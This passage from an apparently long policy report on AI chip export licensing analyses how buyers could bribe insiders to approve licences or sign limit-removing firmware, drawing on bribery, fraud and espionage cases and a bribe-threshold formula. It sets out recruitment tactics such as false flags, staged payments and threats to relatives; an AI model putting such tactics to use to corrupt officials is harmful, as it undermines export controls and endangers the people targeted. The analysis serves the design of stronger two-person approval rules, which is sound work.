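A senior executive can share in such profits without receiving anything from the buyer. Someone with $100 million of company shares would gain $5 million if the extra sales raised the share price by 5%. But those shares can also lose value. Supermicro's stock fell by about 12% in after-hours trading on the day of Liaw's arrest (Fortune, 2026), which would have reduced the value of a $100 million holding by about $12 million.

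Unvested shares therefore make a bribe more expensive, but they also reward employees for approving sales that a strict check would have blocked. This supports Petrie's view that chipmakers should not decide on licences. An engineer who helped release firmware that removes limits could not expect a sales bonus for it, so the buyer would probably have to offer money or something else of value.

### Approving a sale and approving a signature

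The 592 chips that reached China from Keelung will run until they break down, even though Nvidia refuses to service or support diverted systems. If the chips had needed a weekly licence to keep running, the regulator could have stopped renewing it as soon as the investigation began. The resale profit would also have been smaller, because buyers would not have paid $36,000 above cost for a chip that might stop working within days.

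Limit-removing firmware would be harder to intercept than a shipment of servers. Supermicro delivered the servers in phases, so customs officers could still intercept 56 of the 130, but a firmware file has no later phases to stop. Fewer people would also have a chance to notice the file, because it can cross a border without a truck driver, a customs form or a front company in Japan. The buyer would still need all of these to smuggle new chips, but not to unlock chips already in China.

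In Keelung, prosecutors have Chang's e-mail and presumably other company documents. A signing log would be a better record of who approved a signature. It would identify both approvers, but could not show whether either had been deceived. A licensing officer who received the same false inspection report could have put all 1,040 chips on the approved list in good faith, and the security module would have accepted both sets of credentials as usual.

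The two kinds of approval also depend on different facts. Whoever approves a sale or a licence has to know where the chips are and who controls them, which usually means trusting a visit, a lease or a location signal. A firmware reviewer can examine the file itself and check it again later. A staged data centre therefore would not fool a firmware reviewer, though a buyer might hide a few malicious lines in the file.

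If licensing duties were separated as suggested earlier, the chipmaker and the government would each gather their own evidence. A chipmaker's employee could visit the site and record the serial numbers, while a government official checked the electricity supply with the grid operator and verified the chips' identity and location remotely. A buyer with one insider at the chipmaker would then also have to bribe the official or forge the evidence the official relies on.

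## Bribed insiders in other industries, and how often insiders collude

There are too few cases in the chip trade to show what insiders usually charge, but there are more in other industries. Hackers who stole at least $100 million from Brazilian banks in 2025 had paid an insider about $2,700. A manager who sold secret hacking tools got at most $4 million for thefts that cost the employer $35 million. These cases suggest that a buyer of chip licences might not have to pay an insider much of what the licences are worth.

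Both of those insiders could act alone. Studies of fraud and espionage provide more evidence about accomplices. About half of the frauds in the largest survey involved more than one person, but this does not mean half of all colleagues would agree to help.

### Bribes to unlock phones

A chip licence is much like the lock that phone companies put on their phones. The American phone company AT&T sold phones at a discount or in instalments and locked them to its network. An employee with the right login could unlock a phone, which let the owner leave the network without paying off the phone.

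Muhammad Fahd bribed AT&T staff to unlock phones for ineligible customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* says Fahd contacted one employee through Facebook in 2012, under the alias Frank Zhang, and asked that person to recruit others at a call centre near Seattle. The recruits set up sham companies and wrote a fake invoice for every payment they received. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Fahd recouped the bribes by selling unlocks on a website.

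Each bribed employee could unlock phones alone, so Fahd needed several only to unlock more phones. In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a system that made unlocking harder, and the first recruits left or lost their jobs. Fahd then hired a programmer to write malware, and bribed employees installed it on AT&T's computers. Some of it captured the login details of other employees. Eventually Fahd could unlock phones directly from Pakistan.

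A two-person rule that relied on passwords would be open to the same attack, because one bribed signer could steal the other's login. A physical security key carried by each signer would be harder to copy. Employees had been unlocking phones one at a time, and the malware made their approval unnecessary. Firmware that removed a chip's limits would do the same to the signers' approval.

AT&T counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones and put its loss from unpaid instalments at $201.5 million, or about $106 a phone. The Justice Department gives no total for the bribes, but the court ordered Fahd to repay about $877,000 less than the full loss because the bribed employees had already been ordered to repay that amount. If this is a rough guide to what they received, the bribes came to 0.4% of the loss, or 46 cents a phone. Fahd was arrested in Hong Kong in 2018, and a judge in Seattle sentenced him to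 12 years in prison in 2021.

### A login for $2,700

C&M Software connects Brazilian banks to PIX, the central bank's instant-payment system. According to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*, C&M employee João Nazareno Roque told police that he had sold his login to hackers who had approached him. Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist* gives the price as 5,000 reais for the login and another 10,000 for help with a tool to divert the money, about $2,700 in all.

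Estimates of the theft range from about 540 million reais ($100 million) in TechNadu's *Tragic Fall* to a billion reais in Cybersecurity Help's *Brazilian programmer arrested for role in $185 million bank hack*. CyberInsider puts it at 800 million ($140 million). Even on the lowest estimate, Roque received less than $30 for every million dollars stolen.

Roque was a 48-year-old junior developer who had spent 20 years as an electrician. He said he spoke to the hackers only by phone and changed devices every 15 days to avoid tracking, but police arrested him within about a day of the theft becoming public. These details come from the police and Roque's statement, not from a trial.

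Even if Roque valued everything he could lose at only $100,000, by the formula for the reservation bribe, $2,700 would have been worth taking only if the chance of arrest was below 3%. He may have badly misjudged the risk, or had no idea how much the hackers planned to steal.

### A manager with a written contract

Peter Williams knew far more about what he was selling. He was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence company L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and some of its allies. He had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Lawfare. Over three years from 2022 he stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

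The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says Williams sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and admitted costing the company $35 million. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with a house, watches and jewellery. Lawfare also gives $1.3 million as his reported proceeds, so "up to $4 million" may include money that the broker promised but never paid. Williams received between 4% and 11% of what the company lost.

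He also had written contracts with the broker. No court would have enforced them, but they provided for further payments in return for continued technical support, which gave both sides a reason to keep their word. This is one of the solutions Buccirossi and Spagnolo describe to the problem of who delivers first. A buyer of limit-removing firmware could likewise pay the signer part of the money at once and the rest for versions that work on later chips.

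The 87-month sentence is longer than the five years assumed earlier for a bribed signer, and a senior security engineer facing it would have about $14 million to lose. A $1.3 million bribe would then be worth taking only if the chance of being caught was below about 8%, and a $4 million bribe only if it was below 22%. Williams probably had more to lose than the engineer, so he must have been confident of not being caught, or not have thought about it in this way. The broker lost much less, since the United States could only impose sanctions on it.

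### An offer that an employee reported

In August 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, took an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory to dinner in Reno and, after many rounds of drinks, described a "special project" (Fortune, 2020). The employee was to put malware on Tesla's network while Kriuchkov's partners distracted the company with a flood of internet traffic. The gang would steal data and demand a ransom for it.

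Kriuchkov offered the employee a bribe, payable once the malware was in place. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* puts the offer at $1 million, while SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* puts it at $500,000. According to the Latin Times, the gang expected a ransom of around $4 million, so it was willing to give the employee between an eighth and a quarter of the expected proceeds.

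The employee told Tesla, which promptly called the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The FBI monitored the remaining meetings and stopped the plot. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and faced up to five years in prison, but was sentenced to roughly the time he had already served, followed by deportation. The gang lost a go-between and its chance at the ransom. Criminals who send someone else to make the offer can therefore lose very little from exposure (*K* in the earlier model).

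| Case | Insider | Payment | Value at stake | Payment as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&M Software, 2025 | Junior developer | about $2,700 | $100–185 million stolen | 0.0015–0.003% |
| AT&T, from 2012 | Call-centre staff | about $877,000 (estimated from court orders) | $201.5 million lost by AT&T | 0.4% |
| Trenchant, from 2022 | General manager | $1.3–4 million | $35 million lost by the company | 4–11% |
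| Tesla, 2020 | Factory employee, who refused | $0.5–1 million offered | about $4 million in expected ransom | 13–25% |

One insider was enough in each case, since even at AT&T nobody needed a colleague's approval. The table therefore gives some evidence of what it costs to bribe one signer, but not of how much harder it is to bribe two.

### Why insiders sell for so little

The shares in the table are not strictly comparable. AT&T and Trenchant reported what they lost, which may be more than the briber gained. Fahd's income from selling unlocks is unknown, and the Tesla ransom figure is a criminal's forecast.

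These shares also vary too much to predict the price of a chip licence. For a permanent licence worth $800 million, the share in the AT&T case would give a bribe of about $3.5 million, close to the earlier estimate for a security engineer who sees a one-in-four chance of arrest. The C&M share would give at most $22,000, and the Trenchant share between $30 million and $91 million. But none of these insiders got close to half, which a single signer would get if buyer and signer split the gain equally. If real signers bargain as weakly, a second one would cost the buyer much less than the $93 million estimated under equal sharing.

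One reason is that insiders often do not know what their access is worth. A junior developer who sells a password may not know that it gives access to $100 million. Someone signing a chip licence would know more, because the licence lists the chips it covers and newspapers report what smuggled servers sell for. It is easier to hide the value from someone signing firmware, because the file does not show how many chips will run it.

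Insiders also rarely have more than one buyer, because they cannot advertise a corrupt approval. A buyer therefore only needs to beat the employee's reservation bribe. If two buyers who valued a licence at $500 million and $800 million bid openly against each other, the price could rise to $500 million. Employees also compete with one another without knowing it. Fahd, for example, could have approached almost anyone in the call centre. Williams, by contrast, had something rare to sell and a professional broker to buy it, which may be why he got the largest share of the three who were paid. The few people who can approve chip firmware are more like Williams.

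Known cases may also make bribes look smaller than they usually are, because insiders who accept small bribes may be easier to catch. Someone who takes $2,700 for a crime of this size is probably not a careful planner, while someone who holds out for $20 million may also have planned how to hide the money. Suppose 100 insiders take small bribes and 100 take large ones, and police catch half of the first group and a tenth of the second. Five-sixths of the known cases would then involve small bribes, although only half of all the bribes were small.

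### Offers that leave no record

The Tesla offer became public because the employee reported it. Insiders who refuse a bribe and tell nobody do not appear in court cases, so those cases cannot show how often insiders refuse.

Suppose that criminals approach 100 employees. Ten accept, and nine of the 90 who refuse report the offer. If police discover half of the bribes, the public hears of five bribes and nine reported offers. It would hear of the same numbers if the criminals had approached only 19 employees, of whom ten accepted and nine reported the offer. The acceptance rate is 10% in the first example and 53% in the second.

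In either situation, a buyer with plenty of signers to try has a 53% chance of finding a willing one before anybody reports the offer, because the buyer can move on after a silent refusal. But if two named people must both approve, and they decide independently, both agree in 1% of attempts when the acceptance rate is 10% and in 28% when it is 53%. The public record is therefore least informative about rules that leave the buyer no choice of signers.

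### Accomplices in workplace fraud

The largest survey of dishonest employees is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Two or more people took part in 49% of the cases.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time to detection |
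|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Other employees made up 48% of the accomplices, suppliers 29% and customers 11%. If that breakdown counts each case once, roughly a quarter of all the frauds involved at least two insiders. That figure is more relevant to a two-person rule, because outsiders such as suppliers cannot give the second approval.

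ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get round controls together. Causation may also run the other way, since a large theft can need more people or be more tempting to join. The median loss per person was $55,000 for people acting alone and $62,500 for pairs, so accomplices were not just splitting the same sum.

Frauds with more accomplices were not discovered sooner. Each extra accomplice could give the fraud away but could also help hide it, and these effects seem to have roughly cancelled out. Only 1% of the cases were discovered through a confession, even though half involved somebody who could have betrayed a partner. This low rate is not a fair test of the leniency schemes described earlier, because most of these people probably had no promise of a lighter punishment.

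Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits did, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employee tips exposed nearly a quarter of all cases. The signers' colleagues may therefore be as useful as the signing log for detecting unauthorised chip licences, provided they know enough to notice something odd.

Exposure often did not lead to a conviction. Employers referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those, or 39% of all cases, ended in a guilty plea or a conviction at trial. Of the employers that did not go to the police, 35% feared bad publicity. A government would probably prosecute an official who sold a chip licence, but a chipmaker that discovered a corrupt firmware release might be more tempted to handle it quietly, which would lower the risk for its engineers.

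The survey asked each investigator only about the largest case they had completed in the previous two years or so, and only if they were reasonably sure who had done it. It therefore leaves out undiscovered frauds, unsolved cases and most small thefts. More than a third of the investigators had handled at least 16 cases in two years. An investigator with 15 lone thieves and one large conspiracy would have reported only the conspiracy. Since groups steal more, the true share of frauds with accomplices is probably below 49%.

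The 49% figure also doesn't measure the chance that a colleague would agree to help, which could be much lower. Suppose 1,000 dishonest employees each need a partner and ask one colleague, and 100 of those colleagues agree. Another 100 employees commit frauds they can manage alone. Half of the 200 frauds would involve accomplices, even though only one in ten of the colleagues asked had agreed.

### What American spies were paid

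Spies resemble licence signers more than most fraudsters do, because they hold positions of trust and may deal with a foreign government. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study from the Pentagon's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences.

The payments are known for 172 of them. Ninety-four received nothing, 18 received at least $100,000, and only four of those 18 received $1 million or more. Among those who began after 1990, 68% received nothing and none received as much as $1 million. These amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and $1 million in 1985 would be worth about $3 million today.

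Most of the 94 unpaid spies were not willing to work for nothing. The authorities caught 46 of them before they could hand anything over, and another 24 did not want money. Excluding these two groups leaves 102 spies, paid and unpaid, of whom 78 were paid. A signer might also be able to charge more than a spy, because a buyer can test within minutes whether a licence works on a chip but cannot easily judge a secret document before seeing it.

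A large payment is risky because people notice sudden wealth. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study of 150 spies, found that about half of the 84 who spied mainly for money bought things that seemed beyond their means. Six bought homes, 14 bought vehicles, and 20 spent lavishly enough in other ways that people around them noticed. ACFE found that 39% of fraudsters were living beyond their means. But Larry Wu-tai Chin, who worked for the CIA, invested his payments from China in property and spied for 33 years.

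Vetting at the start of a career would have stopped few of these people. Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few had applied for access to secrets intending to spy, and that at least six passed further security checks while already spying. Similarly, 88% of the fraudsters in ACFE's figures had never faced a fraud charge. About a quarter of the spies had a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. For licence signers, regular checks on debts and personal troubles would probably be more useful than a thorough check when they are hired.

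Both espionage studies rely on public sources, so they leave out spies who were never caught, cases that remain secret, and people whom an agency quietly dismissed. They also leave out everyone who turned a recruiter down. In the earlier study, 31 of the 32 people recruited by a foreign intelligence service went on to pass information, but we can't tell from this how many others refused. The later study includes people who leaked secrets to the press, which raises the share who received no payment.

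### Friends, loyalty and threats

Money was rarely the only motive. Herbig recorded every motive the evidence supported for each of the 67 Americans who began spying after 1990, and judged which was strongest.

| Motive | People who had it | People for whom it was the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 37 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 30 | 24 |
| Wish to please somebody | 22 | 7 |
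| Grievance, usually about work | 20 | 10 |
| Recognition | 18 | 1 |
| Thrills | 5 | 0 |
| Coercion | 2 | 0 |

Only seven of the 67 spied for money alone. Most of the others had a motive besides money, which could lower their price by reducing *m*, the part of the reservation bribe that pays for a signer's scruples. A security engineer with $12 million to lose and a one-in-four chance of arrest has an expected loss of $3 million, and would need no payment if helping the buyer's country or getting revenge on an employer were worth that much to them.

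The wish to please somebody matters most for a two-person rule, because that person may be the other signer. Across all periods, friends or relatives recruited 30 of the 207 spies whose route into espionage is known, or 14%. The share who worked with somebody close to them must be higher, since that count leaves out their recruiters. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, counts as a volunteer, but he recruited his best friend, his brother and his son, partly because he expected to lose his access to secrets when he retired.

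Of the 22 people in the earlier study whom a friend or relative had recruited, 12 were at least partly trying to please the recruiter and 15 wanted money. Often the same person had both motives. A buyer who had bribed one signer might therefore get the second approval cheaply, or for nothing, if the two signers were close. These figures probably understate how often spies would work together under a two-person rule, because most of them could copy documents alone.

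Close relationships also delay reporting. Several wives turned in husbands who were spying, in some cases decades after the spying began. The wife of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, learned of his spying in 1981 and did not report him. A corrupt signer's friend might be just as slow to call the authorities, and the buyer could use the chips for years in the meantime.

A patient go-between can also recruit two insiders separately and give each a different reason to cooperate. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman secretly working for China, did this with two American defence officials. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer from the same country club, wrote 30 reports for $800 to $1,500 each, or at most $45,000 in total. He kept writing them after returning to a government job with access to secrets. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, received restaurant meals,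 gambling money in Las Vegas and the promise of a partnership in a consulting firm.

Kuo told Bergersen that the information was going to Taiwan, which the United States supports, and Bergersen believed him. Intelligence services call this deception a false flag. It lowers the price by making the act seem less serious. A buyer of chip licences could pretend to represent a company in a friendly country that was tired of waiting for its paperwork.

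The FBI came across Kuo's name while investigating another Chinese spy. It arrested Kuo at Fondren's home in 2008, which led it to look into Fondren. Kuo's sentence fell from more than 15 years to five, partly because he helped convict Fondren. Using a single intermediary had kept the deals simple, but it also meant that one person could expose both officials.

Threats were rare among these spies. Coercion was the strongest motive for five of the 68 who began before 1980 and for none of those who began later. The data may undercount coerced spies, since prosecutors might treat a threatened person as a victim, and somebody under threat may go to the authorities early.

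A threat would nevertheless change the arithmetic a great deal. With *T* for the amount a signer would pay to avoid the threatened harm, the smallest acceptable bribe becomes

*b* = (*pL* + *m* − *T*) / (1 − *p*).

For a licensing official with $7 million to lose, no scruples and a 25% chance of arrest, the bribe needed falls from $2.3 million to zero once *T* reaches $1.75 million. Many people would pay more than that to protect a parent or child, if they had the money.

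Reporting the threat would not remove this pressure if the signer's relatives live under the government that made it, because the authorities could do little to protect them. In the earlier study, 84% of the 32 spies recruited by foreign intelligence services had relatives or other ties abroad. Herbig and Wiskoff warn against treating everyone with such ties as unreliable, because 32 people are a tiny part of the millions of Americans who have had access to secrets. A signing office could make threats against approvers' relatives abroad less useful by drawing approvers at random for each request, so that nobody outside knows whom to threaten.
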